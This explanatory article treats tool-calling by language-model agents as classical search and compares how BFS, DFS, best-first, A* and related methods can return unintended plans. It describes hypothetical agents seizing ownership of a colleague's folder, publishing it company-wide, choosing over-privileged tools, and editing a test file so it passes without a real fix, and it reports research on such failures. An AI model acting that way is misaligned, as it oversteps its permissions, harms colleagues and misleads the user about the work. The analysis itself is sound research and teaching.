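# How language-model agents search over tool calls, and when they reach long or unintended sequences first

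## Planning with tools as a search problem

A language-model agent is a program that connects a large language model to software tools. Given a user's task, the model writes a request to run a tool, such as a function, a shell command, or a click on a web page. A program outside the model runs the tool and returns the output to the model as input for its next request. Each use of a tool, with its arguments, is a *tool call*. Most tasks need several calls in a row, and often more than one series of calls would work, so the agent needs a way to choose which series to try and in what order.

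Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a series of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. In *Introduction to AI Planning*, Aiello and Georgievski (2024) trace it to about 1966 and the need to give autonomy to a wheeled robot. Planners mostly work by search: they extend partial plans one action at a time and keep track of those they have yet to extend. The vocabulary of search also describes tool-using agents well, but its guarantees mostly do not hold for them.

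### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This text is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. One user request could lead to hundreds of calls before that happens.

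The program around the model, called the *harness*, executes the tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request. The model receives a schema for each tool, which fixes the form of the arguments, and the result of each call, but never the code that produced the result.

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports back. This takes five tool calls in four passes through the loop. One complete attempt like this, including its calls, outputs and recorded reasoning, is a *run*.

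Bolin points out that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The harness does this so that the system can reuse earlier computation, until a run nears the model's input limit and the harness replaces the history with a summary. Until then, the model's input for each new call is everything that has happened so far. The loop has no step that returns to an earlier point and tries something else. If a call fails, the harness adds the failure to the history and the next call comes after it.

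### States, nodes and the frontier

Aiello and Georgievski define a planning problem as a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of goal states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function δ, where δ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. In their example, a person is in a locked house without the keys. There are eight states, depending on whether the person is inside or out, whether they have the keys, and whether the door is locked or open. The plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave.

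For an agent with tools, take a user who asks it to get a report to a colleague, Dana. The report lies in a folder that the agent's account cannot read. A state here covers who owns the folder, who may read it, where copies of the report lie and what mail has gone out. The actions are tool calls. Two sequences of calls reach the goal:

- request_access, send_email. The agent asks the folder's owner for permission, gets it at once (to keep things simple) and mails the report.
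- list_users, change_owner, copy_file, send_email. The agent looks up the accounts on the system, makes its own account the owner of the folder, copies the report out and mails the copy.

Dana ends up with the report either way. The 2-call sequence is *intended*, meaning the user would accept how it gets the report, and the 4-call sequence is *unintended*. The *length* of a sequence is its number of calls.

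The possible sequences of calls form a tree. Its root is the state before any call, and each branch is one call. A *node* is the state reached after a sequence of calls, and its *depth* is the length of that sequence. *Expansion* means generating the possible next calls from a node, and the *branching factor* is the number of those calls. The *frontier* is the set of nodes that the search has generated and can expand next. A *goal test* checks whether the task is finished at a node.

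Two nodes in the search tree can represent the same situation. For example, an agent that searches for a file three times moves three levels down the tree without changing anything. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) describes language-model search in classical terms. The paper points out that different sequences of reasoning steps can represent the same state of the world, and that a search can discard the duplicates only if it can recover that state from the text.

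*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes generic search as a loop that selects a node from the frontier, generates some of its successors, scores them, updates the frontier and the set of finished solutions, and subtracts what the step used from the budget. Search algorithms differ largely in how they select the node, and that choice can depend on several quantities that are easy to confuse.

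The *path cost* g(n) is the total cost of the calls made to reach node n. If every call costs 1, it equals the depth of n. The *heuristic* h(n) estimates the remaining cost from n to the goal. The *policy* is the model's probability distribution over the next call, given the run so far. A call is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A *score* is the number the search uses to rank nodes. It can be g, h, a function of the policy, or a rating from a model prompted to judge how promising the node looks.

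Sharon observes that the scores in common use estimate the chance of success, whereas a classical heuristic estimates the remaining distance to the goal. A node may be almost certain to lead to success but still be twenty calls from the goal. A search that ranks nodes by chance of success will expand it before a node that is two calls away but slightly less likely to succeed.

### The classical orders of expansion

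Breadth-first search expands every node at one depth before any node at the next, so the first plan it finds has the fewest calls of any plan in the tree. But it has to search many nodes to find that plan. With ten possible calls at every point, there are 10,000 sequences of length four.

Depth-first search expands the node it generated most recently. It follows one sequence until it reaches the goal, a dead end or a depth limit. If it hasn't reached the goal, it backs up to the nearest untried branch. It needs little memory. The first plan it finds can be of any length, depending on which branch it entered first.

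Uniform-cost search expands the node with the lowest path cost g, so it finds the lowest-cost plan. That plan may not be the shortest if some actions have a higher cost than others, as when mailing a client has a higher cost than listing a folder. If all actions have the same cost, the search goes down the tree level by level, as breadth-first search does.

Greedy best-first search expands the node with the lowest h, regardless of the total weight of the path so far. It can be very fast with a good heuristic, but a poor one can lead it down a long path on which every next step looks close to the goal.

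A* (pronounced "A-star") comes from Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. It expands the node with the lowest

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

which is the cost already paid plus the estimate of the cost still to pay, and so an estimate of the cheapest complete plan that begins with the calls leading to n.

A* returns a lowest-cost plan if its heuristic h is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the lowest cost of reaching the goal from any node. In the Dana task, if each call has a cost of 1, a heuristic that equals 1 until the report has been sent and 0 afterwards is admissible, because at least the sending call remains until then. Setting h = 0 everywhere is also admissible and turns A* into uniform-cost search.

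The proof is short, and Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, in *Computational Intelligence*, set it out in a few lines. Suppose A* selects from the frontier a path p that ends at a goal. Nothing remains to pay, so h(p) = 0 and f(p) is just cost(p). Now take any rival plan p″. Some initial part of it, p′, is still on the frontier. A* selected p ahead of p′, so

cost(p) ≤ cost(p′) + h(p′).

Because h never overestimates,

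cost(p′) + h(p′) ≤ cost(p″).

Therefore cost(p) ≤ cost(p″), so no other plan has a lower cost. The search must also stop, which is guaranteed if each node has finitely many successors and every call has at least some fixed positive cost. A* declares success when it *selects* a goal node, not when it generates one, because a lower-cost plan may still be on the frontier.

A* can keep this guarantee without expanding every path. *Informed (Heuristic) Search*, a section of an online textbook, gives an example on a small map where A* returns a path of cost 11 and leaves a path with f = 12 unexpanded on the frontier. Even if that path had led to a huge network, A* would not have needed to explore it.

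Both the guarantee and the saving require h to be a true lower bound, which language-model searches do not have. None of the published systems Sharon surveyed computes h from an explicit model of the domain. They get every value from a language model or another trained approximator, and nothing in the training prevents overestimates.

It is less clear which of these orders a plain agent loop follows when it has no search program around it. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, classify an agent that picks one action at a time as breadth-first because it weighs all the immediate options before going deeper. The label seems wrong, because breadth-first search keeps the options it has not taken and returns to every one of them before moving down a level, whereas the step-by-step agent, by Shahnovsky and Dror's own account, discards them. *Cognitive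 Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) instead describes step-by-step reasoning in text as greedy best-first search under some unknown heuristic that training has left in the model. That may be right, but it is hard to test while the heuristic stays unknown. Hariri and colleagues make a weaker claim that is easier to defend. They class such methods as single-trajectory, with at most one unfinished sequence at any time and no competing frontier. Such a method can recover from an early mistake only by making revisions further along the same path.

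### Where tool use departs from the classical setting

A classical planner can use a rule to list every action that applies in a state, even when the list is very long. Aiello and Georgievski give a logistics case with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the single action "load" has 45 million instances. A language model provides no such list. Sharon estimates the number of distinct next steps at roughly the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the step's length in tokens, so systems sample only a few candidates. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), a planner could propose up to four candidate plans for each task, and it proposed 3.35 on average over 15,598 attempts.

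A search that samples candidate calls can't rule out a call just because it wasn't drawn. If a call has probability p under the policy and the system draws b candidates independently, all of them miss the call with probability (1 − p)^b. For p = 0.05 and four draws, that is about 0.81. Expanding the same node again may therefore turn up new calls, which never happens with a classical planner. Asking the model to list several different options at once does not reliably help. Sharon warns that these options tend to cluster around a few likely ones and are often less varied than independent samples.

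The proof that A* finds an optimal plan also fails here, even with a perfect heuristic. It assumes that the frontier contains some initial part of every rival plan, but if the model never produced a plan's first call, no part of that plan is there. With sampled calls, A* can guarantee only the optimal plan within the tree built from those samples, and breadth-first search can guarantee only the shortest plan in that tree.

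A classical planner also has a transition function, which gives the result of each action. In STRIPS, a classical planning language, each action lists its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, so the planner can work out the result of a thousand-step plan without executing it. A language-model agent has a schema and perhaps a sentence of description for each tool. A capable model can often predict what change_owner will do, but it learns the actual effect only by running the call and reading the output, which may be incomplete. A call that changed a folder's owner and also cut off three colleagues may return only "success". Shahnovsky and Dror accordingly model web tasks as partially observable, meaning that the agent never sees the complete state. Classical planning also assumes that only the planner's actions change the world, but other people also make changes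 in a shared file system.

Some harnesses can refuse to run a tool call. In Anthropic's kit, the model then receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output. In search terms, the agent learns that a branch that looked open is closed only by trying it.

The goal also differs. In classical planning, the goal is a set of facts, and a plan succeeds only if it makes them all true, whereas a user gives an agent its goal in a sentence. Sharon sorts the goal tests in use into three kinds: a program checks the answer (does the expression equal 24?), a language model judges it, or the system carries out the solution in an environment and inspects the result. The plain loop need not include any of these. It stops when the model writes a message without a tool call, which Bolin describes as the signal of a termination state. In Anthropic's example, the agent ran the tests before it reported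 success, but the loop would have ended even if it had not run them.

A goal stated in a sentence also leaves things out. A program that checks the outcome might test "Get the report to Dana" as something like "Dana's inbox contains the report". Both the 2-call and the 4-call sequence pass that test. The change of ownership is a *side effect*, a change to the environment that is not part of the goal, and a test that covers only the inbox cannot detect it.

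### Probabilities for the Dana task

Comparing ways of searching in this example requires a policy. The numbers below are invented, and each is the probability of a call given the calls to its left.

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended sequence | request_access 0.1 | send_email 0.9 | | |
| Unintended sequence | list_users 0.6 | change_owner 0.7 | copy_file 0.8 | send_email 0.9 |
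| Repeated file searches | search_files 0.3 | | | |

The three opening calls account for all the probability at the root. The file searches repeatedly find the same unreadable folder. After the opening call, any probability not shown in the table belongs to calls that do not reach the goal.

Suppose the harness can try calls in a copy of the file system, so a search can explore several branches before any call takes real effect, and each expansion generates every call the policy allows. Breadth-first search expands the root and gets three nodes at depth 1, for request_access, list_users and search_files. None passes the goal test, so it expands all three before going deeper. Expanding request_access generates send_email, which gives Dana the report and ends the search with a sequence of two calls. By then the search has followed the unintended sequence no further than change_owner, also at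 depth 2, and has not generated copy_file or the send_email at depth 4.

The probabilities did not affect this result. Breadth-first search would have returned the same two calls even if request_access had a probability of 0.01 in the table, as long as it was among the calls generated at the root.

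## Intended sequences and short sequences are different things

Breadth-first search returned the intended sequence in the Dana task because that sequence was the shortest one that passed the goal test. The search had no information about what the user would accept. Adding one tool is enough to make it return a sequence the user would reject.

### What makes a sequence intended

A sequence is *intended* if it passes the goal test by means the user would accept if they knew what every call did. It is *unintended* if the user would reject the means with the same knowledge, whether the sequence passes the test or the agent only pursues it in order to pass. Both terms refer to the user's intentions, not the agent's. The definitions assume the user knows what every call did because users rarely watch them all. A user who sees only that Dana has the report may be happy with an agent that took over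 a colleague's folder to get it.

A failed attempt can also be unintended. If an agent makes itself the folder's owner and then gets an error from the mail server, it has not passed the goal test, but the user would still object. A *mistake* differs in that the agent follows an acceptable route but gets a step wrong, for example by obtaining permission and then mailing the report to a different Dana.

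Side effects don't determine whether a sequence is intended either, since even the intended sequence has some. The call request_access adds the agent's account to the list of those who can read the folder and sends the owner a message, both of which the user would accept. An agent that searches the owner's private mail for a copy of the report may change no files or permissions, but the user would still object.

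A sequence that carries out a harmful request still counts as intended. If the user asks the agent to take away a colleague's folder, then list_users followed by change_owner is what the user wanted. The colleague would object, and perhaps the agent should have refused, but that is a separate question about harm to other people.

### Short or long, intended or unintended

In one simulated task, an agent has to publish an article, and the possible sequences of tool calls include every combination of intended or unintended and short or long. The task comes from ToolPrivBench, which Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* to study agents that pick tools with more authority than the task needs. Each task offers three standard tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. The first call to each standard tool returns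 a temporary error. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark with a rule that a second call to the same standard tool succeeds. Qwen3.5-397B produced three of the sequences below under different prompts. The long intended one is hypothetical, but the rules allow it.

| | Short (2 calls) | Long (4 calls) |
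|---|---|---|
| Intended | Standard tool 1 fails; the agent calls it again and it works | Standard tools 1, 2 and 3 each fail once; the agent calls tool 1 again and it works |
| Unintended | Standard tool 1 fails; the agent switches to a higher-privilege tool | Standard tools 1, 2 and 3 each fail once; the agent switches to a higher-privilege tool |

A search that ranks finished sequences by their number of calls cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom one. The row labels are somewhat disputable because they rest on a judgement about authority rather than on users' reactions. The label for the long unintended sequence is the most disputable. The benchmark's main measure doesn't count that sequence as over-privileged, because the agent had tried every standard tool, and an editor with a deadline might well accept it. Parkinson and colleagues treat it as avoidable because a retry would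 have worked.

### The same gap in classical planning

Classical planners have a simple version of this problem, because they count any state in which the goal facts are true as a goal state. If the domain has n facts and the goal specifies k of them, there are 2^(n−k) such states. With 20 facts and a one-fact goal, there are 524,288 goal states (some perhaps unreachable), and the planner treats them all as equally good.

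In Aiello and Georgievski's locked-house example, the goal is to be outside with the keys, and the plan leaves the house open. Locking the door would still satisfy the goal, but it would take at least one more action, so a planner that minimises length doesn't do it.

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) let Gᴴ be the goal a person specified and G* everything they actually wanted. The specification is misaligned if some action sequence leads to a state that contains Gᴴ but not all of G*. In their example, a user asks a robot for tea. The optimal plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard, but the user wanted good tea and did not think to say so. A single plan like this is enough to make the specification misaligned, but whether the planner returns it depends on the order of search.

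It can also cover objections to the steps taken, because a planner can record what happened along the way as facts about the final state. For example, "the agent has read the owner's mail" can be one of those facts if someone includes it in the planner's model.

Planning research has seldom had to deal with this problem. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) point out that researchers have often written the model and the goal together, so the goal covers exactly the parts of the modelled world they wanted changed. The paper also notes that the standard benchmarks assume complete goals.

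A language model might do better than a classical planner here, because it can guess what the user left out. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested this on 500 problems from five standard planning domains. They hid one to five of the goal's facts and gave the model a plan that showed what the user expected to happen. None of the models asked a question unprompted. Qwen3.5-27B had the best result, recovering 52% of goals exactly in the Rovers domain, but it recovered 12% in another. Prompting the models to question a simulated user helped in some cases and hurt in others. Gemma-4-26B rose from 13% to 42% on block stacking, but Qwen fell from 52% to 37% on Rovers.

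These conditions are hard because the hidden facts were chosen at random, so common sense about what people want was little help. A model should find it easier to guess that nobody wants a private folder made public.

### A one-call route to Dana

The Dana task could also include a tool, publish_folder, that makes a folder readable by the whole company and mails its files to all staff. It runs with administrator rights, so it works on folders that the agent's own account cannot read. After this one call, "Dana's inbox contains the report" is true, but everyone else's inbox contains the report too.

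Breadth-first search expands the root and generates request_access, list_users, search_files and publish_folder. Because publish_folder passes the goal test, the search stops and returns that one call. It never reaches the send_email call that would have completed the intended sequence.

A* also selects publish_folder and reports success. With unit costs and the earlier heuristic, which is 1 until Dana has the report, the node after publish_folder has f = 1 + 0 = 1, and the other three have f = 1 + 1 = 2. The search and the tool are both working correctly, and a better admissible heuristic would not help because the lowest-cost plan is now the unintended one.

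### What the remedies need to know

Planning researchers have several ways to steer a planner away from such results, but all of them require someone to supply information beforehand.

*Action costs* are the simplest way to make A* return the intended sequence. Here, it is enough for publish_folder to cost more than 2 and every other call to cost 1. Someone has to set the cost high enough, because a long enough intended sequence will exceed any finite cost. At a cost of 10, publish_folder would still be cheaper than an intended sequence of eleven calls. A high cost also doesn't prevent the planner from choosing publish_folder. If the folder's owner is away and doesn't answer the request, the planner returns the next cheapest sequence, even if it includes that call.

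Parkinson and colleagues tried something similar on language models. They added a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description, and left the model free to ignore them. A language model drafted the costs for all 3,264 tools from their names and descriptions. An independent human rater scored a sample and came within two points on 88% of the costs. On Qwen3.5-397B, the added notes cut the share of runs that used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the standard ones from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share completed without any higher-privilege tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%, so the costs mostly changed the order in which the model tried its tools. The share completed without a higher-privilege tool reached 51.1% when the prompt also told the model to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level first.

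*Soft goals* are facts the planner should preserve if it can, and it takes a penalty for each one it gives up. With a penalty of 5 on "the folder is still private", publish_folder has a total score of 6 (lower is better), so the planner chooses the two-call sequence instead. The designer has to list the facts and set a penalty for each. A soft goal about the final state also misses temporary harm, as when an agent publishes a folder, takes what it needs and makes the folder private again.

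*Constraints on the states a plan passes through* deal with that case. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study planners that are given a formula that must stay false throughout the plan. Their techniques include learning, during the search, which states inevitably lead to a violation. The formula could be "someone outside the team can read the folder". This approach needs no numerical penalties, but someone has to think of the condition beforehand.

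*Minimising side effects explicitly* requires less foresight, at least in its basic version. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) converts the problem into one with action costs. Once a plan reaches its goal, it must include an extra action for each fact that the goal does not mention. That action has a cost of 0 if the fact is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. Ordinary actions have a cost of 0, so the lowest-cost plan is the one that changes the fewest of these facts, however long it is.

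In a company of 200 people, this would rule out publish_folder, which puts the report into 199 inboxes too many. It would do little to rule out the four-call sequence, which changes the folder's owner and creates a copy of the report. That is two changes, the same number as the intended sequence, which adds a read permission and sends the owner a message. Counting changes does not show which ones matter. In one of the paper's test problems, the plan that changed the fewest facts cut side effects from six to two but made another agent's goal unreachable, which the ordinary plan had not done.

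For that reason Klassen and colleagues also minimise the number of other agents' goals that a plan makes unreachable. In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot cross the oil. The direct route blocks three goals that the animals might have, while a plan with extra cleaning steps blocks one. The planner needs a vocabulary that includes oil, and a list of the possible goals with the agent and weight for each. It takes 38 seconds on this problem, compared with half a second for ordinary planning.

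Researchers have met related difficulties with agents that learn from rewards. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, warn that an agent penalised for any change to its environment would also resist changes that other people make. On a shared drive, it might undo a colleague's edits. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead reward an agent for preserving its ability to do later tasks. That avoids the incentive to interfere, but if the reward considers only the agent's own ability, change_owner looks harmless or even useful, even though it hurts the former owner.

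*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) uses "side effect" in a narrower sense. It deals with actions that have several possible outcomes. A *reduced model* ignores some of these outcomes to save time, and if an ignored one happens, the agent has no planned action and must replan. The side effect is having to replan somewhere unsafe, like a delivery robot that slides off the pavement and stops in the road to replan. The paper's method keeps all the outcomes for actions that are likely to lead to unsafe states, and only the most likely outcome for other actions. In an electric-car charging problem, this reduced the average number of such side effects from between 12 and 20 to zero. A person has to specify in advance which features make a state unsafe. Because the omission is in the model of what actions do, a complete goal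 would not fix it. A tool-using agent could have the same problem if it takes over a folder, finds that the copy fails, and has to replan while the owner is locked out.

### Are shorter plans safer?

One natural argument is that none of this is needed, because a search that prefers short plans should mostly return intended ones. Every call can change something, so fewer calls mean fewer side effects. Routes the user would reject also usually need extra steps to get around a permission or a lock, as with the four-call sequence for Dana.

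The premise about side effects holds if all calls are about equally risky. If each call has an independent chance q of doing something the user would mind, the chance that at least one of n calls does so is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.02, that is about 4% for two calls and 33% for twenty.

But some calls are riskier than others. A search for the shortest plan favours calls that accomplish a lot at once, and those often have the widest effects. It also drops any step that doesn't contribute to the stated goal, such as locking the door, cleaning up the oil, making a backup or asking for confirmation. Among sequences that use tools of similar scope and include the same precautions, the shorter one is probably safer, but someone has to judge scope and precautions before using length as a guide.

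The premise about extra steps does not always hold for code. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to fix failing tests, and the agent does so honestly in five calls, one of them to read the source file. An agent that edited the test to expect the wrong answer could skip the source file and finish in four. The difference grows with the difficulty of the bug, since a real fix may take many attempts while rewriting the expected value takes one. A preference for short plans therefore favors the wrong plan most strongly on the hardest tasks.

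A defender of the argument can answer that the user should have made the test file read-only. The shortcut would then need at least one more call to get around the protection, and on a simple bug it would no longer be shorter than the repair. This is good advice, but it means that whether unintended routes are longer depends on how well someone foresaw and obstructed them. On a hard bug, even a guarded shortcut may be shorter than the repair.

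Length may also give no guidance. In ToolPrivBench, any of the six tools can complete the task in one call, so they are tied on length until an error occurs. Yang and colleagues designed the tasks this way, so the benchmark shows how models choose when length doesn't help, but not how common such ties are in real toolkits. Half of the tools are higher-privilege, so an agent choosing at random would start with one in half of the tasks. With no special instruction, the eight models that Parkinson and colleagues tested did so in between 0.2% and 12.9% of tasks. The tool descriptions may explain part of this, since it is explicit in some of them that the tool bypasses validation, and a search that only counts calls doesn't use that information.

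## Search rules that score the branches

A model given the description of publish_folder can predict that a mailing to the whole company would probably annoy people. If a search ranks nodes by the model's scores, that prediction can affect which call comes first. But a short sequence then no longer comes first just because it is short. In the Dana task without publish_folder, each of the common search rules can return the unintended four calls instead of the intended two.

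### Depth-first search

Depth-first search ranks nodes only by when it created them, newest first. A score can only affect the order of siblings or which ones the search skips.

In Dana's case, the result depends on which branch the search enters first. If it starts with list_users, it continues through change_owner and copy_file to send_email and returns four calls, with request_access still on the frontier. If it starts with request_access, it returns two calls. Only the depth limit in this rule concerns length. A limit of three would produce the two-call sequence even if the search started with list_users, because it would have to backtrack after copy_file.

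ToolLLM (Qin and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to web services. Its benchmark, ToolBench, covers 16,464 real APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another). In *ToolTree* (2026), Yang, Han and colleagues described ToolLLM's method as a depth-first planner guided by a model's scores, and re-ran it on newer models. The ability to back up raised the pass rate by a few percentage points. With GPT-4o, ToolLLM's method passed 54.9% of ToolBench tasks, compared with 52.4% for ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool calls along a single path. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 38.8% and 34.3%.

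*ControlLLM* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) restricts the tree before the search begins. It builds a graph that links each tool to the types of resource it accepts and returns, such as an image or a video. A language model splits the user's request into subtasks and works out the input and output types of each. A depth-first search then starts from the available inputs and follows the links, with a default length limit of ten. It records every sequence whose last tool returns the right type of output. When the search ends, a language model picks one of the recorded sequences.

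Collecting all the solutions removes most of the effect of search order. Both Dana sequences would be on the list in either order, and the model would choose between the one with two calls and the one with four. The list can also contain padded solutions, because the printed algorithm keeps extending a sequence after recording it. The goal test only checks that types match, so any sequence that ends in an image is a candidate for a subtask that asks for an image.

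Scores come in as a filter. A language model rates how relevant each neighbouring tool is, and the search follows some of them. Liu and colleagues tried four filters on about 100 instructions, with three annotators voting on the solutions:

| Tools followed from each node | Average tools visited | Solved, all tasks | Solved, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring one | 4 | 49% | 19% |
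| The best three | 121 | 88% | 76% |
| All above a threshold | 236 | 93% | 81% |
| All | 3,444 | 97% | 91% |

Following only the best-scoring tool takes little computation, but one wrong score can cut off every route to the goal. The default threshold rule succeeds slightly less often than following everything, but its search is about fifteen times smaller. Irrelevant tools also appeared in only 3% of its solutions, compared with 6% when the search followed everything.

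The best competing system, HuggingGPT, solved 59% of all tasks and 33% of the hard ones. Most of ControlLLM's lead comes from the fine-tuned model that its default version uses to split requests into subtasks, not from the search. When ChatGPT split the requests instead and the rest of the system stayed the same, success fell from 93% to 64%.

### Best-first search

In language-model systems, greedy best-first search usually ranks nodes by an estimated chance of success, v(n), instead of h, so the rule is

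next node = the n on the frontier with the highest v(n).

Suppose a model scores request_access at 0.4, perhaps because owners sometimes refuse, and search_files at 0.3. On the other route, it scores list_users at 0.5, change_owner at 0.7 and copy_file at 0.9, because the report seems closer after each call. The search expands the root, then list_users, change_owner and copy_file, and reaches the email. It never expands request_access, even though the goal was one call beyond it. The search would still have followed the long route if it had been ten calls longer, as long as each call scored above 0.4.

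In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) used a rule of this kind for an agent that clicks and types on websites. The search takes the top state off the frontier and scores it. If the score reaches a threshold θ, or the search has used up its budget of c states, the search stops and the agent goes to the best-scoring state found. Otherwise, if the state is not at the maximum depth d, the model proposes b next actions, the harness runs each one, and the resulting states join the frontier. The experiments used d = 5, b = 5 and c = 20, and the agent could take at most five actions in total.

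The score comes from GPT-4o, which is given the task, the screenshots and the actions so far. It rates the state as successful (1), unsuccessful but on track (0.5) or unsuccessful and not on track (0), and the system averages 20 such ratings. Koh and colleagues describe the method as loosely inspired by A*, but the ranking leaves out path cost, so length matters only through the caps on depth, actions and budget.

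On this scale, a judge that made no mistakes would give 0.5 to every unfinished state on the way to success, whether the goal was one call away or ten. An unfinished state can score higher only if some verdicts are wrong. For copy_file to get 0.9, the judge would have to call the task done in at least 16 of its 20 verdicts, even though the email had not been sent.

The order also depends on when the search scores each state. Scoring every new state immediately would require more website resets, so each state joins the frontier with its parent's score and gets its own only when the search takes it off the frontier. Suppose the root of the Dana tree scores 0.3. All three opening calls then join at 0.3, and the result depends on how the search breaks the tie. If request_access comes off first and scores 0.4, its send_email joins at 0.4, comes off next and completes the short sequence. If list_users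 comes off first and scores 0.5, change_owner joins at 0.5, and the search follows the long route without trying the other opening calls.

On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 web tasks that involve images, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. On the text-based WebArena, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. The relative gain was largest on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where success rose from 12.7% to 22.2%.

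A shallow search produced most of this gain. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 32.0% with search one action deep and 37.0% with search five actions deep. Web agents can also improve without search. The same paper lists AgentOccam, which relies on a better-designed input and no tree search, at 43.1% on WebArena.

### A* with estimated costs

A* adds the path cost back in, so every extra call counts against a sequence. This helps only if the estimate of the remaining cost is roughly accurate.

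In this example, each call counts as one step, and a model predicts how many calls remain. Its predictions are correct for the long route, but after request_access it predicts four more calls (a form, a reminder, a manager's approval and the email) when only the email remains. After search_files it predicts five.

| Node | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| request_access | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| search_files | 1 | 5 | 6 |
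| list_users | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| change_owner | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| copy_file | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| send_email, long route | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The search selects the nodes with f = 4 one after another and returns the long route without selecting request_access, which has f = 5. An estimate of 2 after request_access would still have been too high, but f would have been 3, so the search would have taken the short route.

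The earlier proof that A* finds a lowest-cost plan shows how much an error can cost. Suppose h never overestimates by more than ε, and let C* be the lowest cost of any plan in the tree. When A* selects a finished plan p, some initial part p′ of the best plan is on the frontier, so

cost(p) ≤ cost(p′) + h(p′) ≤ C* + ε.

Here ε = 3 and C* = 2, so the search could not have returned a plan of more than five calls. Greedy best-first search has no such bound. This bound is an advantage of A*, but only if g measures what one cares about.

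In ToolChain*, an A* search over tool calls, g does not measure length. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ToolChain*, have the model propose ten next calls at each expansion and merge the duplicates. The cost of a call is

√(1 − m) · √(1 − q),

where q is the share of the ten proposals that chose this call. The other quantity, m, measures how closely the plan so far matches the most similar plan in a memory of successful ones. It is the length of the longest subsequence the two plans share, divided by the length of the shorter plan. The path cost g(n) adds up these costs along the path.

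The heuristic has the same form:

h(n) = √(1 − r) · √(1 − d/D).

The term r reflects how late the call usually comes in the plans stored in memory. The model also generates a complete plan from this point, and d/D is the node's depth divided by the length of that plan. Zhuang and colleagues chose this indirect estimate because models tend to overestimate their chances of success when they rate them directly.

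These formulas don't guarantee that h is admissible. A call on which all ten proposals agree has zero cost, so a long run of such calls can also have zero cost while h is still positive.

In the Dana task, the long route can cost as much as the short one under this rule, because its four calls are all likely while one of the short route's two calls is unlikely. For its mathematics experiments, the paper drops the memory terms, which leaves a cost of 1 − q per call and h = 1 − d/D. If each q equals the call's probability in the Dana table, the short route costs 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the long route costs 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0.

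| Node | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| request_access | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| list_users | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| change_owner | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| copy_file | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| send_email, long route | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The search returns the long route. It may also expand some of the file searches, but these don't reach the goal. Although the imagined plans behind this table are all correct, h estimates the remaining cost after request_access at 0.5, when it is really 0.1. Even with a better h, A* could return either route, because the two tie on g.

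The paper reports that a search using only h becomes a greedy strategy that favours the plans with the fewest actions. Average success with GPT-3.5 falls from 68.5% to 40.3%, and success on trip booking falls from 90.8% to 34.9%. In the table above, h alone would pick request_access and then the email, which is what the user wants, but a trip-booking plan with the fewest actions presumably leaves out calls that the booking needs. With only g, average success was 62.3%.

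The full ToolChain* system scored 68.5%, compared with 64.8% for the best competing method, a Monte Carlo tree search. With GPT-4, the scores were 74.7% and 72.1%. ToolChain* was also several times faster. These results come from four environments in Xu and colleagues' ToolBench, a different benchmark from the ToolBench released with ToolLLM.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search revises its opinion of a branch each time it visits it. One round has four steps:

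1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the search moves down the tree, at each node taking the call with the highest value of a formula, until it reaches a node it has not expanded.
2. *Expansion.* It adds one or more possible next calls to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates how good the new node is. The classic way is a *rollout*, in which the policy plays on to the end and the search scores the result.
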